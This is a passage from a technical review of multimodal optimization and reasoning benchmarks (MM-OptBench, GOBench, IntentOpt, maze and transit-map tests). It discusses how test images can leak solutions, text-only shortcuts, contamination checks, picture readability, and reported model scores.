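Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a filter that removes every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, it removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. MMMU-Pro was already designed to exclude questions that a text-only model could answer.

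These percentages overstate how many questions have a shortcut, because the filter also removes lucky guesses. MicroVQA's questions have five options, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, and the filter would remove all of those. The individual results are more informative. GPT-5.1 answered 44% of MicroVQA correctly without the images, compared with 20% expected from guessing. On the questions that survived the filter, it scored only 15.4% with the images, worse than guessing. Because the filter kept only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, it may have favoured those whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

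*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan et al., 2026) uses a filter that is less sensitive to luck. It gave five smaller models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks without the images and collected eight answers per question from each model. It removed a question if more than half of the 40 answers were right, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. The filter removed 40.7% of the questions. Average accuracy without the images was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. The filter probably misses questions that only a stronger model could answer from the text.

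A model that answers correctly without the image could be using a text-only shortcut or memory, and neither filter separates the two. In *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate them for 2,548 multiple-choice questions, most from Vietnamese school-leaving exams and driving tests. They used an AI model and human checkers to decide which questions needed the image, and concluded that 93% did. But five commercial models still averaged 51.47% without the images, compared with 25.92% for random guessing.

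Dang and colleagues argue that the models eliminated unlikely options and used subject knowledge, as students do in exams. They sorted the answers of two models by the reasoning given. Elimination and subject knowledge accounted for 63% of Claude Sonnet 4.0's answers and 78% of Gemini 3 Pro's. Sonnet's reasoning never included a claim to remember a question. Gemini's did for 253 questions, but only 54% of those answers were correct, and the researchers could match only 56 of the 253 questions to the original exam. Removing those 56 from the benchmark changed the models' average score by 0.06 points.

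This makes exam technique a plausible explanation for most of the 51%, but the case against contamination is weaker than the small change suggests. It relies on models' own reports of what they memorized, and a model can output a memorized answer while describing it as the result of elimination. The exams are public, so the questions could easily have been in the training data. The continuation test from the November study would give better evidence, but it needs a base model, and companies rarely release the base models behind their commercial systems.

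Text-only shortcuts should be much rarer in MM-OptBench, because the text often contains none of the numbers and the model must produce an exact value. A model may still be able to guess the answers to a few problems. For example, the answer to a graph-colouring problem is a small whole number (5 for one of the medium instances), so a `solve()` function that always returned 5 would sometimes be right.

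Li and colleagues shrank the images for three of the weaker models, which is the closest the paper comes to a blank-image test. Average accuracy fell from 16.1% at full size to 11.0% at two-fifths of the original width and height, and to 2.4% at one-fifth. A text-only shortcut would work equally well at any image size, so such shortcuts probably explain very little of these models' scores.

The fall doesn't rule out a leak, because most marks that gave away the solution would have become illegible along with the data. It also wouldn't rule out contamination in a later model. The text of the network problem described earlier would fit many networks, so a model that had memorized the answers would still need the picture to select the right one.

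### Erasing marks and permuting labels

Erasing the suspect mark is the only one of the four tests that isolates solution leakage in a picture. The designer should redraw the picture without the mark instead of painting over the mark, because paint could cover public data or leave a gap with the same shape. For the delivery map, that means drawing every road with the same thickness and comparing the scores on the two versions. If the thickness also showed how much traffic each road could carry, redrawing would remove instance data, and even a model that didn't use the leak would score lower.

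This test only works if the designer has noticed the mark. It can also miss a leak if the model is strong enough to solve the problems without help. In that case the score stays the same, but a weaker model could still get the answer from the picture.

Oracle reading, in which the model gets the exact instance data as text, goes further by removing the picture and any marks on it. In a typical run, the share of problems solved by the six general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested rose from 29.4% with the pictures to 51.7% with the data. If the pictures commonly revealed answers that the models could use, removing the pictures should have lowered the score. The rise suggests that the difficulty of reading the pictures outweighed any such help. However, a leak in a few pictures or one type of problem wouldn't show up in this average.

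Permuting labels works best when the answer is a label. Dang and colleagues shuffled the answer options to check whether models favoured particular letters, and average accuracy changed by only 0.33 points. This small change also makes it unlikely that the models had memorized the correct letters, though they could still have memorized the text of the correct options.

The renaming test is of little use when a benchmark scores the optimal value. Renaming the machines in the job-shop problem leaves the optimal value at 21, so a model that had memorized that number would still be right. Doubling all nine durations would expose the memorization, because the optimal value would become 42, but it would also create a new instance.

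Shuffling can also make a leak look like contamination. If a table lists the items in the solution first, putting the rows in random order removes the leak, and the score falls as it would for a model that had memorized the old order. The designer could tell the two apart by generating new instances with the original program, since a model that used the leak would do well on them and one that relied on memory wouldn't.

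### What authors mean by "leakage"

Authors use "leakage" for several of these faults, sometimes with the same adjective.

| Phrase | Who uses it | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Solution leakage | Li and colleagues | The test picture |
| Solution leakage | Song | The text of a SWE-bench bug report or its comments |
| Answer leakage | Yuan and colleagues | The wording of the question or its options |
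| Benchleaking | *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* | The training data |

The remedy a paper proposes usually makes clear what it means by "leakage". *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for preventing "benchmark leakage" in a set of 18 tasks with images, audio and video. The method keeps the answers to the private test sets from the public and adds watermarks to the data. These measures make sense for preventing training on the test data, but they would not fix an image that shows its own answer. Researchers concerned with that problem inspect or redraw the image. If a question can be answered from the text alone, they remove or rewrite it.

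When a paper says only that its benchmark has no leakage, the reader has to find out what the authors checked. Researchers who only searched the training data for test questions would miss a route highlighted in an image, and if they only inspected the images, they would not learn what a model has memorized.

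## What each kind of picture shows and withholds

The answer to a delivery problem is a set of lines on a map, the answer to a power-generation problem is a list of which generators run when, and the answer to a graph-colouring problem can be a single number. Anyone checking a picture for leaks therefore has to know what a solution to that kind of problem looks like. MM-OptBench applies one rule, solver-safe disclosure, throughout, but what the rule keeps out of a picture depends on the problem family. Li and colleagues illustrate the rule with examples from five of the six families and separately describe what the pictures for the sixth, planning, leave out.

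The formulation offers a fairly mechanical way to apply the rule. Most letters in it are either parameters, whose values belong to the instance data, or decision variables, whose values the solver chooses. For the problem of shipping goods through a network at the lowest cost, the formulation is:

- minimize the sum of c·x over all arrows
- subject to flow out − flow in = b at every node
- with 0 ≤ x ≤ u on every arrow

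The parameters are the cost of sending one unit along an arrow (c), the arrow's capacity (u), and the supply or demand at a node (b). The only variable is the flow on each arrow (x). A safe picture shows every b, c and u but no x. The example that Li and colleagues print does this.

The same quantity can be a parameter in one problem and part of the answer in another, so sorting the letters doesn't settle every case. In some MM-OptBench problems, the planner has to open a fixed number of sites, so the model must be given that number. In ordinary facility location, the solver chooses how many sites to open, so a heading such as "open 3 sites" would leak part of the decision. Similarly, in the power-generation example, the fact that all three generators start switched off is instance data, but whether they are on or off in any later period is part of the answer.

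The table applies the rule to typical problems from each family. The last column gives a drawing that is familiar to people who work with such problems and that a designer might copy without thinking.

| Family | What the picture shows | What it leaves out | A familiar drawing that gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Supplies, demands, capacities, costs | Flow on each arrow, links to build | A flow diagram with arrows labelled "3 of 5 used" |
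| Location, covering and assignment | Sites, opening costs, customers, coverage circles | Opened sites, who serves whom | A service map joining customers to their warehouses |
| Scheduling | Order of operations in each job, machines, durations | Start times, order of jobs on each machine | A Gantt chart |
| Planning | Demand in each period, costs, output limits | The on/off plan, each generator's output | A stacked chart of output by generator |
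| Routing | Coordinates, demands, time windows | The tour, or each vehicle's route | A route map |
| Combinatorial and logical | Weights, conflicts, logical clauses | The chosen subset, colouring or assignment | A coloured graph |

### Networks, sites and routes

Textbook flow diagrams often label each arrow with two numbers, the flow and the capacity. MM-OptBench's shipping problems also put two numbers on each arrow, but they are the capacity and the cost. The two kinds of diagram can look the same, so a checker has to compare the labels with the instance data to tell them apart.

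A maximum-flow diagram can leak its optimal value without showing any flows if it marks the smallest cut. A cut is a set of links whose removal separates the start from the end, and by a standard theorem, the smallest total capacity of any cut equals the largest possible flow. In the four-link network from *GOBench*, where the largest flow from A to D is 7, the smallest cut consists of the links from A to C (capacity 4) and from B to D (capacity 3). Lecturers often draw a dashed line through the links in the smallest cut, but on a test image that line would reduce the problem to adding 4 and 3.

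Network design adds the question of which links to build. The picture has to show every link the planner could build, with its costs and capacity, whereas an engineer's drawing of the finished network would show only the links the planner chose.

Whether lines between two groups of items leak the solution depends on the problem. In facility location, a line from a customer to a site normally means that the site serves that customer, which is something the solver is supposed to decide. In an assignment problem, such as matching workers to jobs, MM-OptBench draws a line for every compatible pair. These lines are instance data, and the solver must choose among them. The diagram would leak the solution if it showed the chosen lines in bold.

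The facility-location example has four candidate sites and five customers. A coloured line, labelled with the radius, runs from each site to the edge of its coverage circle. The line can point in any direction without changing the instance, but if the drawing program aimed it at a customer the site serves, it would look like an assignment line.

The picture for a travelling-salesman problem shows the cities and their coordinates but no connections. Drawing a line between every pair of cities would be safe, because the lines would include every possible tour, but it would clutter the picture. The vehicle-routing maps show some connections in the smaller instances, and the choice of connections could leak the solution. A program could safely join each customer to its three nearest neighbours, since that rule uses only the coordinates. If it instead chose connections to make sure they included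 the solver's routes, the model would have fewer routes to consider, even with decoy lines mixed in.

A vehicle routing picture can also reveal part of the solution without route lines. The solver decides which vehicle serves each customer, so colouring customers by vehicle would reveal that division and leave the model with a few short tours to find. In problems with time windows, the picture shows when each customer will accept a visit and how long the visit takes. It leaves out the arrival times because the solver chooses them. When the vehicles differ, a separate table lists each type's capacity, fixed cost and distance cost, but not which vehicles to use.

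### Plans over time and matrices

The power-generation example spreads its data over three panels. The first is a table of costs:

| Generator | Cost per megawatt-hour | Cost of starting up |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | $8 | $40 |
| G2 | $11 | $32 |
| G3 | $18 | $20 |

The second panel plots the demand in each of four periods, and the third shows each generator's minimum and maximum output. The task is to balance cheap electricity against expensive start-ups while meeting the demand exactly. The table lists the generators from cheapest to most expensive per megawatt-hour. This order is a useful hint about which to run first, but it isn't a leak because anyone could work it out from the costs alone.

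Power companies commonly plot a plan like this as a stack of coloured bands, one for each generator, with the height of a band showing its output. Total output has to equal demand, so the top edge of the stack is the demand curve. The second panel can therefore show that edge but not the bands beneath it, because they would reveal the answer.

In the staff-planning problems, too, a picture of the problem can look like the solution. One of the pictures is a table of when each worker is available, and the solution is a roster. Both could be grids with a row for each worker, a column for each shift and marks in some of the cells. A mark in the availability table means that the worker could take the shift, while a mark in the roster means that the worker will. A designer who passed the roster to the drawing program by mistake would get a normal-looking picture. Production-planning problems are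 easier to check, because a chart of stock levels over time can't be drawn from the problem data alone. The model gets the demand, costs and capacity for each period, but the stock levels also depend on the production amounts chosen in the solution.

The last family mostly uses tables and matrices, where a solution would usually appear as an extra row or column. This could be a column of ticks beside the items in a larger version of the cabin bag problem, or a row of true and false values under the variables in a logical problem. A checker can look for these fairly easily, but the order of the existing rows can also leak a solution.

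The choice of picture matters in graph colouring because a diagram of circles and lines has a circle for each point, which a plotting program may fill with colour by default. MM-OptBench instead uses a matrix with a row and a column for each point and a mark wherever two points are linked, which leaves no obvious place for a point's colour. A legend could still reveal the optimal value. One of the medium instances has 15 points, 51 links and an optimal value of 5, so a legend with five coloured squares would reveal that value even if no point were coloured.

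Shading is safe when it represents instance data. In the logical problems, each row of the matrix is a condition, and the marks show which variables can help satisfy it and whether each must be true or false to do so. Li and colleagues shade the rows by type of condition, such as "at least one of these" or "at most one of these". If they shaded the mark that satisfies each condition in the solver's assignment, a model could copy much of the assignment from the shading.

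### The operation chart and the Gantt chart

A safe scheduling picture can look very similar to one that leaks. The job-shop problem with three jobs and three machines, whose optimal value is 21, is small enough to compare them in full. Li and colleagues draw it as an operation chart, which contains the following data:

| | First operation | Second operation | Third operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | Machine 1, 2 units | Machine 2, 6 units | Machine 3, 7 units |
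| Job 2 | Machine 2, 1 unit | Machine 3, 5 units | Machine 1, 6 units |
| Job 3 | Machine 3, 8 units | Machine 1, 5 units | Machine 2, 8 units |

The formulation has variables for the start time of each of the nine operations and for the finishing time of the whole schedule, which the solver minimizes. Within a job, each operation can start only after the previous one finishes. If s₃₁ and s₃₂ are the start times of job 3's first two operations, then s₃₂ ≥ s₃₁ + 8, because the first takes 8 units.

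Two operations on the same machine can't overlap, but the data don't determine which goes first. The formulation therefore needs a yes-or-no variable, y, for each such pair. Job 1's first operation and job 3's second both use machine 1, which gives:

- s₁₁ + 2 ≤ s₃₂ + H(1 − y)
- s₃₂ + 5 ≤ s₁₁ + H·y

H is a number large enough to switch a constraint off. If y is 1, the first line makes job 1 go before job 3 and the second line has no effect. If y is 0, job 3 goes first. Each of the three machines has three operations, and so three pairs to order, which makes nine of these choices in total.

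The operation chart shows the values 2, 5 and 8 and which operations share a machine. It omits every start time and every y. It therefore gives the order of operations within each job but leaves the order of jobs on each machine to be solved.

There are six possible orders on each machine, which gives 216 combinations, and only two allow a finish at 21. Job 3 needs 21 units of work, so it can never wait. It must use machine 3 from 0 to 8, machine 1 from 8 to 13 and machine 2 from 13 to 21. Jobs 1 and 2 must finish with machine 2 before job 3 needs it, so job 1 must use machine 1 before time 8. Job 2 can't reach machine 1 until time 13. On machine 3, job 2 must go before job 1, or job 2's last operation would end at 26 at the earliest. The only choice left is whether job 1 or job 2 uses machine 2 first.

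A Gantt chart shows this kind of result, with time running from left to right and a row for each machine. In the version below, each character is one unit of time, the digits are job numbers and the dots are idle time. Job 2 uses machine 2 first.

```
Machine 1   11......33333222222..
Machine 2   2.111111.....33333333
Machine 3   33333333222221111111.
```

On machine 1, for example, job 1 runs from 0 to 2, job 3 from 8 to 13 and job 2 from 13 to 19. The chart shows all nine start times and the finishing time. It also contains the instance data, since the length of each run of digits gives a duration and each job's operations appear in order.

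The Gantt chart would still leak the solution without its time scale. The job orders alone (1, 3, 2 on machine 1; 2, 1, 3 on machine 2; and 3, 2, 1 on machine 3) would settle all nine yes-or-no choices. A model could then recover the start times by beginning each operation as soon as its job and machine were free.

Adding a time scale to the operation chart causes a different problem. If each block's width equaled its duration and every row started at time 0, the chart would look like a schedule in which no job ever waits and machine 3 works on jobs 2 and 3 at once. A model might mistake the blocks' positions for start times, although the chart wouldn't leak the solution because it contains no decisions. The text accompanying the MM-OptBench chart prevents this misreading by explaining that left-to-right order shows only the sequence of operations within a job.

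An empty time axis under the operation chart is a harder case because it can reveal the optimal value without showing any start times or machine orders. A designer might add one to suggest that the model should produce a schedule. If the axis runs from 0 to 21 because the program took the finishing time from the solver's record, it reveals the number that MM-OptBench checks. The part of solver-safe disclosure about decisions wouldn't obviously exclude this axis, but the part that limits pictures to the public instance does, because the optimal value isn't in the instance data.

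An axis that ends at 21 could be based on the solver's record or on the longest row, because job 3's durations also add up to 21. Changing the instance slightly would show which one the program used. If job 1's last operation took 9 units instead of 7, machine 3 would have 22 units of work and the best schedule would finish at 22. The axis would then end at 22 if the program used the solver's record, but still at 21 if it used the longest row. Replacing the solver's record with a false one would also show which one it used.

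A designer who wants an axis can end it at 48, the sum of all nine durations. Running the operations one at a time would take that long, so every sensible schedule fits, and a viewer can infer very little about the best one from the number.

Other scheduling problems need different pictures. When several machines can do the same job, MM-OptBench shows which machines are eligible and how long each job takes, but not how the solver divides the work. For projects whose tasks compete for workers or equipment, it shows which tasks must come before others and what each one requires. The picture could also include each task's earliest possible start, ignoring the competition, because that can be found by adding durations. A chart of how many workers are busy each day would leak information about the solution, because it depends on the schedule.

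### The same problems in NPHardEval4V

*NPHardEval4V* (Fan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) used images of several of the same problems to test an earlier generation of models. It started from a text-only benchmark with nine types of problem and 100 instances of each, with programs that turned the data in the questions into images. This method is fairly safe because a program that has only the question has no solution to copy, although it could still work one out.

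One of the shortest-path problems has four links: 0 to 1 with length 1, 1 to 3 with length 9, 0 to 2 with length 2, and 2 to 3 with length 4. The text asks for the shortest path from 0 to 3, and the picture shows the network. The shortest path goes through 2 and has length 6. A textbook would probably print that path in bold, which would reveal the answer.

For travelling-salesman problems, Fan and colleagues draw the connections and write a distance on each, while MM-OptBench gives only the coordinates. Neither picture shows the tour, but the written distances save the model some arithmetic.

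The graph-colouring example in *NPHardEval4V* shows seven uncoloured points, and the accompanying text allows three colours. Three is the smallest number possible, because points 4, 6 and 7 are all linked to one another, and it is enough for the whole graph. Stating this number doesn't give away the answer, because the model has to say which point gets which colour. The same text would be a complete leak in MM-OptBench, where the score depends on the number of colours.

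The knapsack picture shows each item as a block whose size depends on its weight, with the weight written on the block and the bag's capacity printed above. The blocks look a bit like a packed bag, as a leaked solution would, but they include every item. In the published example, the eight weights add up to 37 and the capacity is 40, so the best choice is to take everything. This makes the example a weak test, but the picture doesn't leak the solution, because the program would have drawn all eight blocks whatever the answer was.

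For meeting scheduling, the image is a calendar of when each person is free, without the meetings. Other problems hardly need a drawing. If the task is to find the smallest number of edits that turn one string of letters into another, the image shows only the strings. Even the spacing between letters could leak a solution here, because people usually explain the answer by lining up the strings with gaps where letters have to be added or removed.

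### Mazes and transit maps

Likewise, in a maze puzzle, the walls, start and goal are public, and the path is the solution. The instructions for *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that generate images, describe two versions of each picture. The model receives a maze with a green S and a red E and has to draw a red line between them. A reference image used for grading already shows the correct line. The two images differ only in that line, so a model sent the reference image by mistake would only have to copy it.

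*When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) describes 10 × 10 mazes whose generator first chooses a solution path of the required length. The finished image shows the walls, open cells, start and goal, but does not mark the path. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one route between any two open cells. If the generator opened only the cells on the chosen path, those cells would reveal the answer, so the maze also needs dead ends for the solver to rule out.

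The generator in *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) places walls and traps first, and a standard search algorithm then finds the shortest paths. The benchmark has 110 mazes, with grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20, and the model must return the exact moves. The goal is unreachable in 31 of the mazes, so whether a path exists is also part of the answer. The picture must not reveal this, for example by using a different colour scheme for mazes with no solution.

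The scores in Rodríguez Salgado's experiments suggest that the pictures don't reveal the path. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set with reasoning at medium effort, but only 15 with reasoning switched off. Those 15 included all eight in a group of nearly empty grids with straight-line paths. A visible path should have helped the model solve the other mazes too, since following a marked line takes little planning. The pictures could still contain a subtle mark that the model failed to notice.

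Transit maps are very unlikely to leak a solution, because they weren't drawn for a test and their designers couldn't have known which journeys the questions would ask about. *ReasonMap* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses published maps of 30 cities and has 1,008 questions about travelling between two stops. Each question names the stops, so the map needs no extra marks. The risk would arise if somebody replaced the map with a screenshot from Google Maps or its Chinese counterpart Gaode, which supplied the reference routes, because services like these normally highlight the route they recommend.

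A model's training data may already cover the city in a real map, a problem MM-OptBench avoids by using invented networks. Feng and colleagues found that models could answer some questions without the map, although most did noticeably worse.

Shang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *MapTab*, come closer to an optimization benchmark by combining 328 real maps with tables of invented data. The maps cover metro networks and tourist attractions. The tables give the time, price, comfort and reliability of each stop and connection, and the question sets the importance of each. The best route is the one with the lowest cost J:

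J = w₁T + w₂P + w₃(1 − C) + w₄(1 − R)

T and P are the route's total time and price, and C and R are its average comfort and reliability. All four are on a common scale, and the weights w add up to 1. The map shows which stops are connected, the tables and the question supply the remaining information, and no part of the input shows the best route.

Shang and colleagues shuffle the rows of the combined table for every question "to prevent order-based topology leakage". If the table listed stations in the order a train reaches them, a model could work out which stations were neighbours without looking at the map. In the terms used for MM-OptBench, these connections are instance data, so revealing them wouldn't be solution leakage, which Shang and colleagues prevent by leaving out the route.

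Their results also show that a picture can hint at the right answer without leaking it. Shang and colleagues compared questions where the best route was also a shortest route on the map with questions where it was not. On metro maps, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct found the exact best route in 26.0% of the first group and only 2.7% of the second. The model apparently looked for a short route and mostly ignored the tables. The overall scores imply that the best route was a shortest one in roughly 70% of the questions, so this approach often helped. The hint did not come from a solver, and removing it would require different questions or different numbers in the tables, because the map has to stay as it is.

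## Keeping the picture complete and readable

An image that doesn't leak the solution can still fail if it omits numbers the model needs or makes them hard to read. A checker might mistake the capacities in a shipping network for flows and delete them. A designer might keep every number but pack them so tightly that a reader can't tell which arrow each one belongs to. Li and colleagues therefore require the pictures in MM-OptBench to be information-complete and readable as well as solver-safe.

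### Missing data

In the four-link network from *GOBench*, the capacities are 5 from A to B, 4 from A to C, 3 from B to D and 6 from C to D, and the largest flow from A to D is 7. If the picture left out the capacity from A to C, the largest flow could be anything from 3 to 9, and a model could only guess.

If the picture left out the capacity of the link from A to B, a model could still get the right answer by assuming the link had no limit. Only 3 units can leave B, so any capacity of 3 or more gives a flow of 7. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the picture was complete or that the model read all of it correctly.

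MM-OptBench instructs models not to invent missing or unreadable data and to list their assumptions. But its official score depends only on running the code, so a model gets no credit for reporting a gap and can get full marks by guessing well.

The picture also has to be precise, because the model's optimal value usually has to match the reference to within one millionth. A bar chart with no numbers on the bars would give only rough values. Rounding could cause a similar problem. If a map showed coordinates to one decimal place while the reference solver used three, a model that read the map perfectly would still get the wrong distances.

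Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, describe incomplete pictures in a test that uses flowcharts instead of optimization problems. They asked the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B 720 questions about 240 flowcharts. It answered between 27% and 29% correctly from the images and 87% from a text version of the files behind them. An audit then found that the expected answer to 124 of the questions was "connectedTo", a label from those files that the images didn't necessarily show. The model got 123 of these right from the text and none from the images.

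Without those 124 questions, the scores would be about 33% and 85%, so most of the gap has some other cause. Still, the comparison was biased against the images. Oracle reading, in which a model gets the exact instance data as text, could introduce the same bias. If the text contains something that the picture lacks, the picture will seem harder to read than it is.

### Too many numbers

A complete picture can still be a poor test of optimization modelling if most of the difficulty is in reading it. MM-OptBench's shipping networks range from 6 nodes and 7 arrows to 20 nodes and 52 arrows. With one number for each node and two for each arrow, the smallest has 20 numbers and the largest 124. If a model read each number correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would read all 20 correctly 82% of the time but all 124 only 29% of the time. It would also have to match each number to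 the right arrow.

The flowchart study found a similar effect of size. In another part of the test, the model first transcribed each image and then answered from its own transcription. It scored 39 percentage points lower this way than with the source text on charts with at most 10 nodes, and 85 points lower on charts with 21 to 40 nodes.

Models also differ in how accurately they read images. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested this by asking models which way each of 61 symbols pointed on a chart much like an optician's. In their fast modes, GPT got 97.0% right, Claude 76.3%, Grok 64.1% and Gemini 43.0%. With more time to reason, Grok rose to 96.6% and Gemini to 64.4%. These symbols are much simpler than a planning dashboard, but the spread suggests that a cluttered benchmark could rank models mostly by how well they read the image.

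### When the requirements conflict

Clutter is hardest to avoid when every possible connection matters. In a travelling-salesman problem with 20 cities, any of the 190 connections could be in the best tour. Li and colleagues print only the cities' coordinates instead of drawing the connections, which keeps the picture complete but leaves the model more to do in code.

For other problems, the data is split between a diagram and a table. In the resource-constrained shortest path problem, for example, the goal is to find the cheapest route that stays within limits on resources such as time and fuel. Every link has a cost and uses some amount of each resource. In easy instances, the diagram shows these numbers. In many medium and hard instances, there would be too many labels, so the diagram shows only the links and a table lists the numbers.

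The table is easier to read, but the model now has to match its rows to the links in the diagram, and one mismatch can give the wrong route. Listing each link's start and end in the table would avoid this, but the table would then contain the whole network, and the model could solve the problem without the diagram. The benchmark would then test whether the model can read a table in an image, which is a reasonable skill to test but a different one from reading a network diagram.

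A designer can also make the problems themselves less crowded. MM-OptBench's generator rejects networks with too many links or ambiguous crossings, and maps with cities too close together. This keeps the pictures legible but leaves out some dense problems that a planner might face.

Removing links from a finished picture is riskier. The choice of which links to keep can leak part of the solution, as it can on the vehicle-routing maps. The problem must also have the same optimal value after the links are removed.

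Li and colleagues used automated checks and expert reviewers to assess readability. They estimate that building the benchmark took 800 to 900 hours, much of it spent checking the pictures and whether they agreed with the text. They didn't test the pictures on independent human readers, so they have no figure for how often a careful person would misread one.

### Where to put the data

MM-OptBench usually puts essential numbers only in the picture. A model that ignores the picture will almost always fail, so a high score is good evidence that a model can extract the data, unless the picture leaks the solution. A low score is harder to interpret because the model may have misread the picture or made a mistake in the formulation or the code.

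GOBench's text is complete with or without the diagram, so the difference between the two scores is the effect of adding the diagram. But a model can solve the problem without the diagram, so a high score doesn't show that it can read one, and an unreadable diagram might go unnoticed.

*Vision Language Models for Optimization-Driven Intent Processing in Autonomous Networks* (Ahmed, Zhu and Choudhury, 2026) introduces IntentOpt, a benchmark that combines features of both designs. Each of its 85 problems, most of them about networks, comes in two versions, one with all the numbers in text and one with the numbers only in a diagram. If both versions are complete, comparing results on them shows how much worse models do when they have to read the numbers from a picture.

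### Scores on MM-OptBench

GPT-5.4 solved 52.1% of MM-OptBench's instances with a single answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 51.3%. None of the other four general-purpose models reached 25%. These models date from August 2025 to March 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since, so these scores don't show the limit of what AI can do today.

On average, the six models solved 43.4% of the easy instances, 30.2% of the medium ones and 15.9% of the hard ones. Hard instances tend to have denser pictures and more complicated formulations, so this decline alone doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from reading the pictures.

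Li and colleagues used two diagnostics to separate reading from modelling. One was oracle reading. For the other, they asked the model, in a separate request for each failed instance, to extract the data from the original text and picture without solving the problem. The table shows one typical run, so the scores with the picture differ slightly from the five-run averages.

| Model | Solved with the picture | Solved with exact data | Failures followed by a wrong extraction |
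|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.5% | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1% | 42.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.5% | 31.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.6% | 25.3% | 55.3% |
| All six | 29.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most. With the pictures, it solved fewer than half as many problems as Gemini, but with the exact data it solved almost as many. Its low official score therefore reflects how well it reads these pictures more than how well it formulates problems. MM-OptBench is meant to test reading too, but its scores could mislead anyone choosing a model for text-only work.

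The improvement may overstate the difficulty of reading, because oracle reading can also save the model some calculation. The instance file can include derived data, such as cost tables or a list of which customers each site could serve, which a model using the picture would have to work out. Even with this help, the models failed on 48.3% of attempts, mostly because of a wrong formulation or solving method.

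The extraction results need more caution. The models extracted wrong data after 62.1% of failures and correct data after 32.7%, and the remaining 5.2% gave no usable result. Because extraction was a separate request, a model could have read the picture correctly the first time and incorrectly the second, or the reverse. Li and colleagues also requested extractions only after failures, so it isn't clear how much more common wrong extractions are after failures than after successes. Some extraction errors could be harmless, like a wrong capacity from A to B in the four-link network.

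GPT-5.4 had 300 wrong extractions, fewer than any other model except Gemini. They make up 82.0% of its failures because it made relatively few other mistakes.

The test with shrunken images covered all 780 instances at five sizes, using the three lowest-scoring models. The table gives each size as a fraction of the original width and height.

| Model | Full size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
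| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 21.0% | 20.8% | 19.4% | 13.3% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 14.5% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 12.8% | 14.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Average | 16.1% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

Shrinking the images to a scale of 0.6, which leaves 36% of the original pixels, barely changed average accuracy. The print in the full-size images was probably large enough for these models to read, and their reading errors may have come more from matching numbers to the wrong objects. Stronger models might respond differently, since they solve more of the dense instances, where small print would matter most.

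### Moving the numbers into a diagram

IntentOpt tests the effect of the picture more directly. The table shows results for three commercial models from 2025, each given a plain instruction to write code. "Runs" is the share of problems for which the code ran and produced a solution, and "correct" is the share for which the objective value was within 1% of the optimum.

| Model | Runs, text | Runs, diagram | Correct, text | Correct, diagram |
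|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 92.9% | 71.8% | 85.9% | 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 62.4% | 65.9% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 62.4% | 67.1% | 41.2% |

Ahmed and colleagues emphasize the loss of 12 to 21 percentage points in the share of code that runs. With two other prompt styles, the loss ranged from about 6 to 26 points. The loss in correct answers is larger, at 26 to 41 points, and is a better measure of misreading, because code with a wrong capacity will often run and return the wrong answer. A misread number stops the code from finding a solution only in some cases, such as when the total supply no longer matches the total demand.

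Ahmed and colleagues also reviewed 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42% to reading errors: misread capacities (18%), wrong node labels (12%) and missed links (12%). Another 31% came from mistakes in the constraints.

The diagrams or the accompanying text could account for some of the loss. No model correctly solved the diagram version of any of the five circulation problems, in which flow moves around a network without a fixed start or end. Ahmed and colleagues think the models left out constraints, which is plausible, but a missing number or an unclear instruction could also make every model fail. They don't report text-only scores for each type of problem, which would help distinguish these explanations.

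### Adding a diagram to complete text

GOBench's diagrams affected the models, all from 2025, differently. The table covers 100 maximum-flow problems. "Usable" is the share of answers containing a solution that could be checked, and "error" is the average difference between those solutions and the optimal value.

| Model | Usable, text | Usable, with diagram | Error, text | Error, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
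| Grok-4 | 64% | 100% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 96% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 77% |
| Doubao-Seed | 96% | 98% | 25% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 89% | 77% | 89% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 78% | 35% | 115% | 85% |

Chen and colleagues define the "usable" column in the main text as the share of answers that obey the constraints, but in an appendix they count any answer with a solution that the program could check. The appendix definition fits the results better. A flow that obeys the capacities can't exceed the maximum, so its error can't be more than 100%, but the fine-tuned Qwen model's average error was 115%. The column therefore doesn't show how many solutions were feasible, let alone optimal.

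Grok-4 rose from 64% to 100% with the diagram. Without it, 36 of its answers failed at the first step, numbering the cities in the order given in the text. That step doesn't require a diagram, so the failures look more like incomplete or badly formatted output than difficulty understanding the network. Among the usable answers, the error hardly changed.

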